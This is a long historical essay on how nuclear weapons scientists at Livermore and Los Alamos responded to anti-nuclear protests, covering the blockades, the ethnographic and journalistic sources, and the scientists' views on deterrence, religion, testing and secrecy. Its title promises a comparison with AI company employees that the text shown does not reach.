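# How nuclear weapons scientists responded to protests against their work, and how AI company employees compare

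## The laboratories, the protests and the records of what scientists thought

Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, design American nuclear weapons. Opponents of the arms race gathered outside them from the late 1970s, and in June 1982 police arrested well over a thousand people for blocking the roads into the Livermore laboratory. Many of the demonstrators hoped to reach the government and the public, and some also asked the laboratories' employees to stop their work. An anthropologist's fieldwork, journalists' interviews, oral histories and the scientists' own writing record how the scientists reacted. Protesters outside the offices of artificial intelligence companies now make a similar appeal to employees.

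### What the laboratories do

Scientists at Los Alamos, the first of the laboratories, designed the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Livermore opened in 1952 to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, and the two have been rivals ever since. Every nuclear weapon in the American arsenal had come from one or the other by June 1982, when The Christian Science Monitor's *Why arms protesters in US turn to civil disobedience* described the scene at the Livermore gates. A third laboratory, Sandia, in Albuquerque, engineers the non-nuclear parts. A Kirkus review of a book about the two New Mexico laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, says that Los Alamos designs the "guts" of the weapon and Sandia engineers the system around them.

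Livermore had 7,200 full-time employees at the start of 1984, according to Broad (1984), a science reporter for the New York Times, and Los Alamos was about the same size. (The Monitor wrote of 7,000 "scientists" at Livermore, but that was roughly the number of all employees.) The University of California managed both laboratories for the federal Department of Energy, an arrangement that dated from the Second World War and that many of the protesters wanted to end. Weapons designers, the physicists who work out how a nuclear device will function, were a small minority of the staff. Chemists, engineers and machinists worked alongside them, and other employees did research unrelated to weapons.

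Livermore's main product was the nuclear test, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson explains in *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. Designers competed to propose changes that would make a warhead smaller or lighter, or draw more explosive force from less plutonium. Review committees chose a few. A team then spent months preparing a device, lowered it into a deep hole in the Nevada desert with instruments packed around it, and set it off. Neither laboratory mass-produced bombs; factories elsewhere made the weapons after a round of tests had fixed the design. By the late 1980s the United States was running about eighteen tests a year at up to $50 million each, Gusterson told the physician and anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in a 2008 interview. The last US test took place in 1992.

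The scientists said they did all this for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. A country deters nobody if a surprise attack can destroy its weapons on the ground, or if its enemy suspects that the weapons will not work. So a warhead has to be small enough to fit on a missile that can survive an attack, in a submarine for instance, and reliable enough that both sides expect it to work. Deterrence is also supposed to restrain both sides, since Soviet weapons would deter the United States too. The journalist Sarah Scoles (2025) interviewed staff at all three laboratories and heard versions of this argument at each, in strikingly similar words.

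Most of the protesters also wanted to prevent nuclear war, but they disagreed with the scientists about how to do it. Supporters of the nuclear freeze, an early 1980s campaign for both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, argued that the arms race was itself the danger. By Gusterson's account, they had some success in persuading the public.

### The protests

The first big crowd came to Livermore in the spring of 1979, for a rally organized by the UC Nuclear Weapons Labs Conversion Project, a Berkeley group that wanted to turn the laboratories over to peaceful research. Science for the People's *Challenging the Weapons Labs* gives the group's own count of 4,000 people, who came in a rainstorm. Mass obstruction began later, with the Livermore Action Group, which activists founded in Berkeley in October 1981. Its members belonged to small "affinity groups" and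 looked after others in their group during an action. Each group sent a spokesperson to a council that made the decisions.

Laboratory workers had already faced four blockades in 1982 when a far bigger one took place on Monday 21 June. *Blockading the Bombmakers* (Stallone, 1982) describes how demonstrators closed every entrance before dawn. By 5.30 police were making arrests while cars full of employees sat in the road. As soon as officers had led one line of blockaders away, another formed a little further down, and the police had to repeat the formal warning, the photographs and the handcuffing. Supporters who did not mean to be arrested, known as minglers, filled out each line and left when the officers moved in. Jack Kahn, a senior laboratory manager, estimated that the day's security cost between $500,000 and $1 million. Prosecutors reduced the charges to jaywalking, and everyone arrested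 had been released by midnight on Wednesday.

Sources differ on the number of arrests and demonstrators. *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records* (Ets-Hokin, 2022) gives 1,360 arrests and 7,000 demonstrators over two days. Stallone, who wrote for a movement newspaper within weeks of the event, reports 1,332 arrests among about 4,000 people on the Monday and 89 more on the Tuesday, a total of 1,421. The difference in arrests hardly matters. The crowd figures may not conflict, since one covers a single day and the other covers two, but both may well come from the organisers and are best treated as rough estimates.

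A second mass blockade, in June 1983, was harder on the participants. In Waging Nonviolence's *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012), one of them recalls about 1,100 arrests. Most of those arrested refused two years' probation, which would have kept them away from further actions, and spent two weeks in tents on the grounds of the county jail until the authorities gave way. Attendance was down by a fifth from the year before, according to *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983* (Haber, 1983). Haber, an organiser, was worried. The group had a network of more than 2,000 activists, but thirty or forty people did most of the organising, and she thought its reliance on civil disobedience shut out anyone with a job and a family. That autumn the group agreed to add legal demonstrations and local organising. It held no blockade at the laboratory in 1984, fearing a weaker repeat of the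 earlier ones, and dissolved in 1985.

Protests at Livermore continued after the group ended, with regular demonstrations on Good Friday and on 6 August, the anniversary of Hiroshima. On Good Friday, Christians have held a service and a sit-down at the gates. At the twentieth, 150 people came and police arrested 62, The Nuclear Resister reported. Turnout varies with the news. More than 1,000 people came in August 2003, the year of the Iraq invasion, when the government was also paying for studies of a new "bunker-busting" bomb, as the Daily Bruin (2004) reported. In August 2025 around 100 came and police cited nine, according to Kelley and Yundt's *Nine people block entrance to Livermore Lab* (2025). A year later demonstrators joined hands across the road for about half an hour and police cited thirteen, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *Activists gather at Livermore Lab to demand nuclear abolition*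 (2026). Kelley and Yundt also work for Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group.

Los Alamos had nothing comparable in the early 1980s. The closest thing to evidence from that decade is a remark, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, from someone at one of the New Mexico laboratories about activists who occasionally drove up in vans to hand out literature. Larger gatherings came after the Cold War. Around 2000, Democracy Now!'s *Conference and Protest at Los Alamos* announced a demonstration of just over 500 people as probably the largest ever held there, though protests at Livermore had been many times larger. The Nuclear Resister's *Los Alamos* describes an anniversary rally from about the same time. More than 300 people picnicked and listened to speakers at Ashley Pond, the park in the middle of town, then walked nearly two miles to the laboratory's administration building. There, 60 of them stepped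 over a rope put up by security guards, who photographed them and led them to a bus.

Since then, turnout has ranged from dozens to hundreds. *Protestors fight nuclear research at UC-managed labs* (Taylor, 2005) reported hundreds of protesters for the sixtieth anniversary of the bombings. In 2012, at least 50 people took part and police arrested six for blocking the road, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Activists arrested at Los Alamos lab gates on Hiroshima Day* (2012). *Mutual Respect Framed LANL Protest*, by the local reporters Gordon and Kendall, describes the police chief shaking a demonstrator's hand. In 2018, 85 people marched, which was considered a good turnout. *Peace activists descend on Los Alamos* (DeRoma, 2018) describes how the marchers first sat in silence in the park and poured ashes on their heads, a biblical gesture of repentance, and how passing drivers jeered or honked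 in support. At an earlier vigil, residents looked on with mild curiosity and none joined in, according to The New York Times' *Peace Activists Descend on Los Alamos, but Residents Remain Indifferent* (2015).

Geography probably explains much of the difference. Livermore is about forty miles from Berkeley, which had students, churches and an experienced protest movement. Los Alamos is a remote town that exists because of its laboratory. An employee driving to work at Livermore in June 1982 could hardly avoid the demonstrators, while a designer at Los Alamos might have gone the whole decade without having to answer one. Most of the evidence about how scientists responded to crowds of protesters therefore comes from Livermore.

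### Who wrote the scientists' views down

The fullest account is Gusterson's ethnography, a study based on living among a group and observing and interviewing its members over a long period. Gusterson had been working for the nuclear freeze campaign in San Francisco when it sent him to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a weapons designer at Livermore. He was shocked to find that he liked Ramos, he recalled in an interview with Dreifus (2002), *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*. He dropped a plan to do his doctoral research in Africa and moved to Livermore in 1987.

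Gusterson stayed for two years or a little more and lived in three houses, with housemates who worked at the laboratory. He went to different churches in town on Sundays and joined the laboratory's singles group and its basketball and baseball teams. His first interviewee, a designer whose child was a student in Gusterson's department, talked about his life for three hours. The designer referred him to others, and Gusterson asked each new person for more names.

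This is a good way to reach people in a closed community, but it does not produce a representative sample, because people who dislike being studied drop out and friends tend to recommend friends. Gusterson told Caldicott, for instance, that about three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians. He had met some of his contacts by going to church. *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, MIT News' 1996 announcement of his book, applied the finding to "the weapons scientists" in general.

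The same notice makes a worse error by attributing to Gusterson the view that weapons work is "important and honorable". In the sentence those words come from, which the notice quotes further down, Gusterson was describing what the scientist he was debating believed. His own position was more mixed. He told Dreifus that he had absorbed some of the scientists' ease with the bomb and no longer had nightmares about nuclear war. But in the Caldicott interview he sharply criticizes the weapons laboratories. He recalls that a designer denied that the United States had treaty obligations to disarm, which made him so angry that he mailed the designer a copy of the treaty.

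He could eat lunch in the laboratory's cafeteria, but nearly all of the site was closed to him, and he never watched a designer at work. His book, *Nuclear Rites* (1996), is therefore based on interviews and on life in the town, as Yee (1998) points out in a review also titled *Nuclear Rites*. As an unusual safeguard, the book ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people in it, including laboratory employees, church leaders and activists.

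The writer Paul Loeb, who had published a study of another weapons site, reviewed the book in *Inside the Bomb Factory* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) and complained that Gusterson hid behind theory instead of judging whether the designers were right. Loeb objected to the book's moral stance but disputed little of its factual account. He had seen the same combination of technical passion and political silence in his own research, as had others who studied such places. Their agreement is some evidence that the account is accurate, though it would be stronger evidence if any of these writers had started out admiring the weapons programme.

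Debra Rosenthal, a political scientist at the University of New Mexico, interviewed scientists and engineers at Los Alamos and Sandia for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990), some of them in coffee shops. Publishers Weekly called it one of the most chilling books on the arms race, and Kirkus Reviews praised her scepticism. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, reprints passages in *Working with Secrets* that identify one speaker only as "Arnold" and another as a disgruntled young designer. Anonymity let people complain about their employer, which makes the quotations valuable, but nobody can check them. Rosenthal argues that the comforts of the job helped people disclaim responsibility, but that is her own interpretation, and a reader can accept the quotations without it.

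William Broad's interviewees mostly appear under their real names. In a newspaper report in January 1984, he put the critics' objections to the scientists one at a time, including the pope's plea that they leave their laboratories, and printed their replies. Interview's *Reporter William J. Broad spent a week with the scientists* recounts how he lived among young physicists at Livermore that May and followed them to work and to restaurants. His book *Star Warriors* came out the next year. No other source is as close in time to the blockades. But Broad was writing about O Group, some fifty people, mostly in their twenties, who were working on ideas for nuclear-powered defences against missiles. They made up less than one per cent of the staff. They also thought of themselves as people who would do away with the bomb, so an older designer of ordinary warheads could not have answered the pope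 in the same way.

The anthropologist Laura McNamara spent six years from 1997 observing weapons scientists at Los Alamos, and describes the work in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a Sandia report. She names access and money as two main reasons so few anthropologists have done anything similar. But she studied how the laboratory coped with the end of testing, and the mass blockades had taken place fourteen years before she began.

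Oral history interviews fill some of the gaps. The American Institute of Physics holds a long one with Tom Ramos, the designer from the high school debate (Zierler, 2021, *Thomas Ramos*). It dates from almost four decades after the blockades, and the institute warns that memories change and that interviewees edit their own transcripts. By then Ramos was writing a history of Livermore's weapons programme for the laboratory. He had resolved to say nothing bad about any person or organisation in it, and classification officers reviewed his draft sentence by sentence. Insiders' accounts are therefore slanted too, in the opposite direction from those of the visiting critics.

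The largest collection of interviews about Los Alamos mostly leaves out the weapons designers. From 2000 onwards, Peter Malmgren, a cabinet maker who had studied anthropology, recorded 150 people, mostly technicians, tradespeople and other support workers, because he thought the scientists had already had their say. He describes the project in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Peter Malmgren's Interview* (2017). He recruited many of the speakers outside a public meeting about illnesses among laboratory workers, so people with a grievance over their health were more likely to be included. The speakers can tell us much more about what the laboratory meant to families in the surrounding villages than about how physicists justified working on warheads.

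None of these people was interviewing inside Livermore in June 1982, and no known survey compares employees' answers to the same questions before and after a protest, so it is hard to say how many minds the demonstrators changed, in either direction. Gusterson's sample is also biased, because he arrived five years after the largest blockade and found his interviewees through people who still lived and worked in the town. Anyone whom the protests had persuaded to resign in 1982 and move away was much less likely to be interviewed.

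## How physicists came to regard bomb design as ethical work

### Taking the job

Few of the physicists Gusterson interviewed at Livermore had set out to design nuclear weapons. In his TEDx talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he recalled asking them why they had taken the job after graduate school. They described a relaxed laboratory with supercomputers and the latest lasers, where people worked in teams and nobody had to wear a tie. They said little about politics. A university professor who had trained several future weapons scientists told Gusterson that they had been his kinder, gentler students, and that the cut-throat ones had become professors.

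The other careers open to a new PhD looked worse to them. According to MIT News's summary of Gusterson's findings, universities paid poorly and made young physicists write grant proposals and fight for tenure, while jobs in industry offered less freedom in research. In the 1989 magazine article *At Peace With the Bomb*, Hugh DeWitt called the laboratories' jobs some of the best available to American scientists, with high pay, security, travel to meetings and generous pensions. DeWitt, a theoretical physicist at Livermore since 1957, had never designed a weapon and was by then criticizing the laboratory in public.

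Some recruits had few options. Gusterson told Dreifus about one man who had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student and finished his degree when physics jobs were scarce. He was deciding between designing conventional weapons and designing nuclear ones.

A few had more personal reasons. The designer who gave Gusterson his first interview came from an aristocratic family in North Korea, had escaped as a very young man, and wanted to help fight communism. Another designer, whom Gusterson calls Sylvia, was a Japanese-American physicist whose aunt had witnessed the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. According to a summary of her case on a teaching page at McMaster University, Sylvia found the work interesting, but she thought she had joined because big weapons frightened her and she wanted to see for herself what was going on. A physicist at Los Alamos told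 Rosenthal, in a remark that Kirkus Reviews quotes, that bombs are a lot like stars, but nobody gets to design a star. The physics was still a draw in 2024, when Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, said in its *Voices of deterrence* that he had wanted to study applied physics since high school and could think of no physics more applied than nuclear weapons.

Paul Brown, who worked on weapons at Livermore, put more weight on duty. In *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989), he wrote that most of the weapons scientists he knew cared as much about doing something important for national security as about solving very hard physical problems. He was addressing a conference on the ethics of military research, so he had reason to emphasize the public-spirited motive. The humbler answers that Gusterson collected are probably a better guide to why scientists joined. People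 who have spent years defending their work as a public service might be expected to remember joining for that reason, and most of his interviewees did not.

Scientists outside the weapons groups at Los Alamos and Sandia told Rosenthal that bomb design was dull. John Manley, a veteran of the wartime bomb project, thought it about as exciting as designing a new toothbrush, in a passage reprinted in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Work Atmosphere*. Only a small fraction of Los Alamos scientists applied to join the design group run by a man Rosenthal calls Karl. Anyone who disliked bomb work could find other research at the same site, so a designer had usually chosen first to work at the laboratory and then to work on the bomb.

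### Weapons that would never be used

The staff gave much the same reason for thinking the work was right, whatever had brought them in. DeWitt reported that his colleagues at Livermore and Los Alamos would say they worked on nuclear weapons "so that they will never be used", and that most of them thought this was enough to justify a career. Gusterson made a point of asking scientists whether anyone would ever use the weapons they worked on, and they said of course not. They gave the same answer when he asked whether they had nightmares about nuclear war.

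This belief led some weapons scientists to consider nuclear weapons more ethical to work on than conventional ones, the opposite of how most people would rank them. The former Vietnam protester took the nuclear job because he reasoned that armies would use any conventional weapons he designed and people would die, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. A weapons scientist told Gusterson that he could never work on conventional weapons because it would be immoral. Gusterson told Caldicott he was struck that the man felt morally cleaner working on something that could destroy a city than he would have felt working on napalm. Another scientist said he was proud to have saved millions of lives by preventing a third world war.

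Taken literally, though, the belief undermines itself. Brown quotes the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, who pointed out that if everyone is certain a country will never use its nuclear weapons, the weapons deter nobody. Deterrence needs some prospect of use, and that means accepting some risk of it. Brown accepted this, writing that the weapons were "hopefully never used" and describing the laboratories' task as keeping the risk low. That position is more careful than "of course not", but harder to be comfortable with, because a designer who holds it has to admit that his work might kill people and argue that the risk is worth taking.

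Brown argued that each year without a major war between the superpowers added to the case that deterrence worked, and by 1989 the policy had lasted 43 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear war had been one per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding one for all 43 years (0.99^43 ≈ 0.65). Over a century, the same yearly risk gives a 63 per cent chance of war. Someone looking back from 1989 could not easily have told whether deterrence was safe or carried this risk.

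A person can also accept deterrence and still doubt that it requires new bombs. Brown distinguished two versions of the policy. Under "minimum deterrence", a country keeps just enough weapons to do overwhelming harm to anyone who attacks it first. Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, thought that meant a few hundred warheads, perhaps five hundred at most. Under what Brown and some colleagues called "dynamic deterrence", the balance between the two sides keeps shifting, so the country has to keep modernizing its weapons while it negotiates to reduce them. Brown believed stopping the work would make the world less stable.

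The difference matters for the ethics of the job. If McNamara was right, most of the competition to make warheads smaller and lighter was unnecessary, and the argument that nobody would use the weapons justified keeping an arsenal but not spending a career improving it. Only the dynamic version gives designers steady work, so the designers who found it convincing had a stake in it, though that does not make it false.

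The argument also depended on which country had the weapons. Most of the scientists Gusterson talked to thought that Western countries were stable and rational enough to own nuclear weapons but that countries like Iran, Iraq and North Korea were not, so the same work would be unethical there. Gusterson told Caldicott that he found this view offensive and contrary to the evidence, since the United States was the only country to have used nuclear weapons.

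### Liberals and churchgoers

Gusterson had expected to find conservatives who feared communist domination, but he met both Democrats and Republicans. Some had marched against the Vietnam War or taken part in the civil rights movement, and others gave money to environmental causes. It is hard to say how many were liberals. The University of California Press, which published *Nuclear Rites*, mentions "a number" of them, while Gusterson said in his TEDx talk that liberals outnumbered conservatives. Neither claim is based on a full count. Gusterson told Dreifus that Los Alamos was somewhat more Republican.

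This mix of views did not extend to senior management. According to DeWitt, many senior managers, possibly most, were fairly hawkish, saw the Soviet Union as a permanent threat, and did not promote people who disagreed. Designers could still vote Democrat and dislike Ronald Reagan without trouble at work. Supporters of either party could believe in deterrence, which helps explain how people who had once protested against a war could settle into the laboratory without feeling they had changed sides.

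Most of the active Christians, about three-quarters of Gusterson's interviewees, belonged to moderate denominations (Catholic, Methodist, Presbyterian, Episcopalian and Lutheran). He also met atheists, Jews, Unitarians, Mormons and three Buddhists. Most of the scientists saw little conflict between Christianity and their work because they were sure nobody would use the weapons. The exceptions were a handful of evangelical designers, whom Gusterson found the most troubling people to get to know. Some believed their work was part of God's plan, foretold in the Book of Revelation, to dissolve the earth in fire.

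The American Catholic bishops were less comfortable with the bomb than the scientists in their churches were. In 1983 the bishops issued a pastoral letter that accepted nuclear deterrence only conditionally and for the time being. Ministers in Livermore had congregations full of weapons scientists, and a priest who preached the bishops' doubts would have been questioning the work of many of his listeners. Some local churches still attacked the laboratory in the 1980s, and MIT News reports that some scientists who were Christians suffered greatly when they did.

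Around 1984 several Catholics at the laboratory approached John Cummins, the bishop of Oakland, and pointed out that his diocese contained two weapons laboratories, a large university and a major seminary. They persuaded him to pay for a series of private discussions of the bishops' letter, and Brown took part. The organisers kept the press out so that people would speak freely. Brown recalled that at first the two sides failed to address each other's points. The seventh meeting, at Livermore in December 1988, drew almost 100 people and passed without the expected rows.

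Father Bryan Hehir, a principal author of the bishops' letter, spoke in the series. He said he had no objection to weapons laboratories pushing for new technology, since that was their job, but he wanted politicians to listen to the scientists and then decide on other grounds. In a later lecture at Stanford, he said the country needed excellent people working on a stable nuclear balance as much as it needed them in arms control. A Catholic designer who had worried about the letter could take a good deal of comfort from hearing this from Hehir.

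Regular churchgoing is weak evidence of a troubled or even an active conscience. A young physicist at Los Alamos told Rosenthal that everyone there went to church on Sunday, including the atheists. Rosenthal suspected boredom. She writes, in a passage from the Los Alamos Study Group's *Community Life*, that the town had about 250 voluntary organisations, for everything from chess to coupon clipping, and that church was one more reason to leave the house.

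### From proposal to crater

New designers learned as apprentices until they got a nuclear test of their own. The main work began when the review committees, which Gusterson places in the Pentagon, put a designer's proposal on the "shot schedule". Gusterson told Dreifus that an elite designer then spent eighteen months preparing. Laura McNamara's *Representing Time* (2002) gives a range of six months to five years, depending on how complicated the test was.

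At Los Alamos, X Division, the designers' department, then issued a "design release", which started work in the rest of the laboratory. As *TRUTH is Generated HERE* explains, the team ran preliminary experiments with conventional explosives, chose a hole in the Nevada desert, worked out how to record the explosion, reviewed the safety and security plans, and built the device and a rack to hold it. Hundreds of people could be involved, from radiochemists to crane operators and secretaries, and nobody understood every part of the process.

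In the last weeks before a test, designers worked seventy or even eighty hours a week, and Gusterson heard of people sleeping on cots in their offices. According to Rosenthal, the cardinal rule at Los Alamos was "Don't Slip a Shot", which meant never falling so far behind that the test was delayed. Some designers burned out and moved to other divisions. Those who stayed became close to the chemists, engineers and machinists on the team, but their families saw little of them.

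Then the team went to Nevada. Once the device and its instruments were in the ground, workers filled in the hole, because treaties did not allow radiation to drift across borders. The scientists watched from a control room, where they saw only needles flickering on oscilloscopes as the instruments took readings in the fraction of a second before the explosion vaporized them. Within a few hours, the ground above usually collapsed and left an enormous crater. The designers felt let down afterwards, because the work that had filled their lives for months was over. Some of them still liked to revisit their craters long after the last test.

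Along with the physics, novices learned to call the bomb in the test hole a "device" and to say that people at a target were "carbonized" rather than incinerated. Images of birth, by contrast, were common. Missiles were connected to the outside world by umbilical cords, and designers joked about postnatal depression after a test. The writer Brian Easlea attributes this to men's envy of childbirth. The scientists Gusterson asked thought that people use such metaphors for any creative work, which is at least as plausible. Gusterson wondered whether the scientists were trying to say that their work was really about life.

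Gusterson's main argument is that successful tests gave designers confidence in deterrence. A designer predicted how the device would behave, spent months overcoming obstacles, and then saw the explosion match the prediction. Gusterson told Dreifus that the lesson was "I'm in control of this." He thinks the scientists extended that confidence from the device to the whole system of deterrence, in which weapons, soldiers and governments must all behave as planned. *Nuclear Rites* calls the tests a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence, according to MIT Technology Review, and treats them as rites of passage. In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, he adds that the laboratory was testing people as much as weapons.

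The claim about status is well supported. Laura McNamara observed the same system at Los Alamos and describes novices taking on more responsibility and risk with each test until they belonged to an elite. A senior designer there told her that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but in weapons design the people who mattered had proved themselves in nuclear tests. Rosenthal dissents, reporting that every designer she asked insisted that the design groups had their own culture, but none could say what it consisted of beyond meeting deadlines and working responsibly. But people often struggle to describe their own customs, so the designers' answers are weak evidence against the accounts of two anthropologists who spent years around them.

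It is much less certain that tests also taught designers to trust deterrence. A successful bomb test is no evidence of how a president will act in a crisis. Gusterson claims that the scientists felt otherwise "at a deep unconscious level", which is hard to confirm or refute through interviews. He is not wholly committed to this claim. When he made it to Dreifus, he also said that scientists just like to do experiments.

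Some of the people closest to the explosions drew other lessons. Gusterson compares three scientists who had watched above-ground tests before a 1963 treaty ended them. One called the result impressive. The second was stunned but also had a heavy feeling and lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and urinated in his trousers, and eventually stopped working on weapons. Designers who joined later saw only the needles on their instruments, so underground testing may have protected their confidence by sparing them the experience that shook the second and third scientists. An engineer who had worked at the Nevada site clearly trusted the bomb to work but sounds much less sure of world leaders. He told Laura McNamara in 1999 that he would like to set off a bomb in front of every one of them, so that they never forgot what they were dealing with.

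The strongest evidence against the view that physicists had to take part in a nuclear test to see bomb design as ethical comes from people who never did. Laura McNamara began her fieldwork five years after the last test, and she found that every weapons expert she met was committed to maintaining the deterrent, including those who had arrived since the Cold War. The newcomers may have absorbed this conviction from older colleagues, but they acquired it without a test of their own. They may be less certain, however. The weapons workers Scoles interviewed for a recent book also believed in deterrence but struggled with self-doubt, according to Scientific American's *The Troubling Mysteries at the Heart of Nuclear Bombs*.

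### How much they thought about it

Critics of the laboratories said the staff had reached this position without much thought. Rosenthal wrote that the scientists she studied never talked about the ethics of their own work and fell back on platitudes about being the good guys. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, believed that most employees, like him, had come because they needed work and the pay was good, and that they had never thought much about whether the work was moral. Gusterson disputes both accounts in *Nuclear Rites*, in pages that the Los Alamos Study Group excerpts.

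Rosenthal's own interviews fit her charge badly. In a passage from the Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence*, an engineer in the weapons division at Los Alamos, a conservative Christian, says that the work worried her at first because it could kill people. She then reasoned that the Russians and the Chinese were building weapons as fast as they could without her Christian ethics, and that bombs would kill people anyway if nobody made them properly. Since someone had to do the job, she thought she might as well do it right. While explaining this to Rosenthal, she stopped and said it was probably a cop-out. She said she saw no conflict with her principles, but that this might be because she did not think about them very deeply.

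Other people set limits on the work they would do. A young Sandia engineer who analysed reactor accidents won a transfer to what he called a dream job, but turned it down when he realized that his research there would end up in bombs. A physicist named Jerry, who worked on radiation-hardened microchips, said that designing weapons would feel too close to pulling the trigger. He admitted that intellectually he could see no difference between weapons design and his own work.

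None of these people had failed to notice the moral question. What the interviews do support is a narrower claim that Rosenthal also makes, that laboratory workers found it easy to dismiss their own reservations. Manley's complaint has a different flaw. He told her that far too few scientists were deeply concerned about the arms race, and that the sponsors of two arms control organisations made up nearly the whole list of those who were. By that measure a designer who had thought hard about deterrence and decided to stay would hardly ever count as having thought at all. (The conversation is in the Los Alamos Study Group's *True Scientists Seek Truth*.)

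Gusterson answers Rosenthal and King by arguing that the laboratory gave its scientists a morality. As newcomers became weapons scientists, they adopted its vocabulary and beliefs, and it shaped what they feared and what excited them. On this account, a committed designer has learned an answer to the ethical question and the feelings that make it seem obvious. The interviews give this argument some support. People with different politics and religions, who had joined for different reasons, defended the work in very similar terms. Sylvia had been frightened of big weapons, but by the time Gusterson met her, she felt she was protecting children and wanted to keep testing to make the weapons as predictable as possible. Gusterson himself stopped having nightmares after two years in the town, though he didn't work at the laboratory.

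The laboratory probably shaped scientists' views, and scientists probably also chose work that fit views they already held. But nobody interviewed the same scientists before they were hired and again ten years later, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The former Vietnam protester, if he remembered correctly, already believed in deterrence when he chose the job. Jerry and the young engineer kept away from bomb design, and the more often people like them did so, the more united the designers would look, even if the laboratory never changed anyone's mind.

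DeWitt had a third, less flattering explanation. He thought most of his colleagues believed in deterrence but didn't think about it much. They enjoyed the technical work, and it could be exciting to fit a hundred-kiloton explosion, several times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, into something as small as a suitcase. They left the question of how anyone might use such a device to Washington. Their managers, in his view, wanted the power that came from keeping a large operation going and the prestige of protecting the country.

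Other evidence supports DeWitt's view of the designers. Most of the scientists Gusterson talked to mentioned only in passing what their bombs would do to people, and one thought the laboratory's work was no stranger than making vacuum cleaners. Publishers Weekly reports that a scientist in Rosenthal's book compares the neutron bomb to a rifle. DeWitt's view of the managers is harder to check because he was attributing motives to people he opposed, although he had worked under them for three decades. Career interests and enjoyment of technical work also don't explain everything, such as why a man who needed a job would refuse on principle to work on conventional weapons but agree to work on nuclear ones.

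Brown objected to this way of arguing. Quoting Nye again, he complained that opponents of deterrence invented theories about its defenders' motives instead of answering their arguments. He had a point, because a physicist's belief in deterrence could be true even if he took the job for the salary and picked up the belief from his colleagues.

He also insisted that weapons scientists thought about these questions more than most of the public did, and that they constantly reasoned and debated. His own paper is good evidence that some did, but it also suggests that they thought more about how to do weapons research honestly than about whether anyone should do it. Brown devotes about five pages to the first question and less than two to the second. In his best example of honesty, Livermore analysts told a presidential commission in 1982 that every proposed scheme for basing the MX missile was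 flawed, while their own laboratory was designing its warhead. Giving the government advice like that takes integrity, but a scientist can do so for a whole career without asking whether to build the warhead.

Gusterson's interviews explain much of this disagreement. When he asked scientists whether they had thought about the ethics of their work, one after another told him he was lucky to have found someone who did, because the others did not. So King and Rosenthal could be right that colleagues seldom discussed the subject, but wrong to conclude that they never considered it. Each scientist apparently took the others' silence for indifference. Gusterson blamed the laboratory for giving them no place to talk about it together, and the Catholics who wanted such a place had gone to their bishop.

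## How secrecy and divided work kept criticism at a distance

Scientists who rarely discussed the ethics of the bomb with colleagues had even fewer chances to discuss it with outsiders. Most weapons work was secret, each employee did a small part of it, and staff used their own terms for it. These arrangements made it easier to believe that a protester was ill-informed or was criticizing somebody else's work, though nobody designed them to shield staff from protesters.

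### Clearance

In the 1980s, every regular scientist and technician at Los Alamos and Sandia had to get a Q clearance, which gave access to secret information about nuclear weapons. The government investigated recruits' backgrounds and usually issued the clearance within six months of their hiring. Even with a clearance, employees were supposed to show a "need to know" before seeing anything top secret. Yee notes that Gusterson treats the clearance process at Livermore as a rite of passage. The checks marked recruits as members of a select community and, according to MIT Technology Review's summary of his findings, reinforced their pride in their skill, knowledge and patriotism.

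Clearance also brought many nuisances, some of which Rosenthal describes in a passage of *At the Heart of the Bomb* that the Los Alamos Study Group reprints. Employees committed an infraction if they closed a safe but left the dial on the last number of the combination, kept an office radio that contained a tape recorder, or did secret work on an unshielded computer, since spies might in theory pick up its signals. At Sandia, employees lost their jobs after three infractions. The man she calls Arnold complained that when he was working on something highly classified, he had to take the papers with him to the bathroom.

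Gusterson argues in *Nuclear Rites* that living with secrecy had three effects on scientists at Livermore. It set them apart as a privileged but rather isolated elite, taught them loyalty to the group, and put them under a vague surveillance that they could end up carrying out on themselves. They often avoided behaviour that might look suspect, such as going to a peace group's meeting. The surveillance was probably the most damaging of the three effects for the protesters, because it gave even employees who were curious about the case against the laboratory a reason to stay away, whatever the merits of that case. Fear of losing a clearance could keep people away even if nobody had ever lost one that way.

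The scientists could not bring work home or explain what was frustrating them. Gusterson told Caldicott that some wives called themselves "science widows" because their husbands were absorbed for months in something they were not allowed to talk about. He told Dreifus that secrecy could cause great distance and pain in a marriage, though he also thought that physicists were generally not suited to emotional intimacy anyway. One wife first learned what her husband's project was when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Gusterson had no clearance, so presumably the husband told him nothing secret and could have told her years earlier, but had kept quiet out of habit rather than because the rules required it.

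But the isolation was not complete. Gusterson says the laboratory applied its rules unevenly and scientists interpreted them in widely different ways. As a foreigner who wanted to study a top-secret laboratory, he had expected a very hard time and was startled when people accepted him. Although they were wary of peace meetings, they told him their life stories, and he was a former campaigner for the nuclear freeze. Secrecy seems to have discouraged them from meeting organized opponents more than from talking to an opponent they knew.

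Secrecy also separated weapons scientists from other scientists. A Los Alamos scientist said his PhD adviser had warned him that he would be lost to civilization up on "the Hill". Others told Rosenthal about academics who refused to send drafts of their papers to anyone doing classified research. Most of the scientists she interviewed regretted that their secret work did nothing to advance their disciplines, and one physicist called classification an abomination from a scientific standpoint. The disgruntled young designer complained that nobody outside his group reviewed its work, so people could do very bad physics without anyone finding out.

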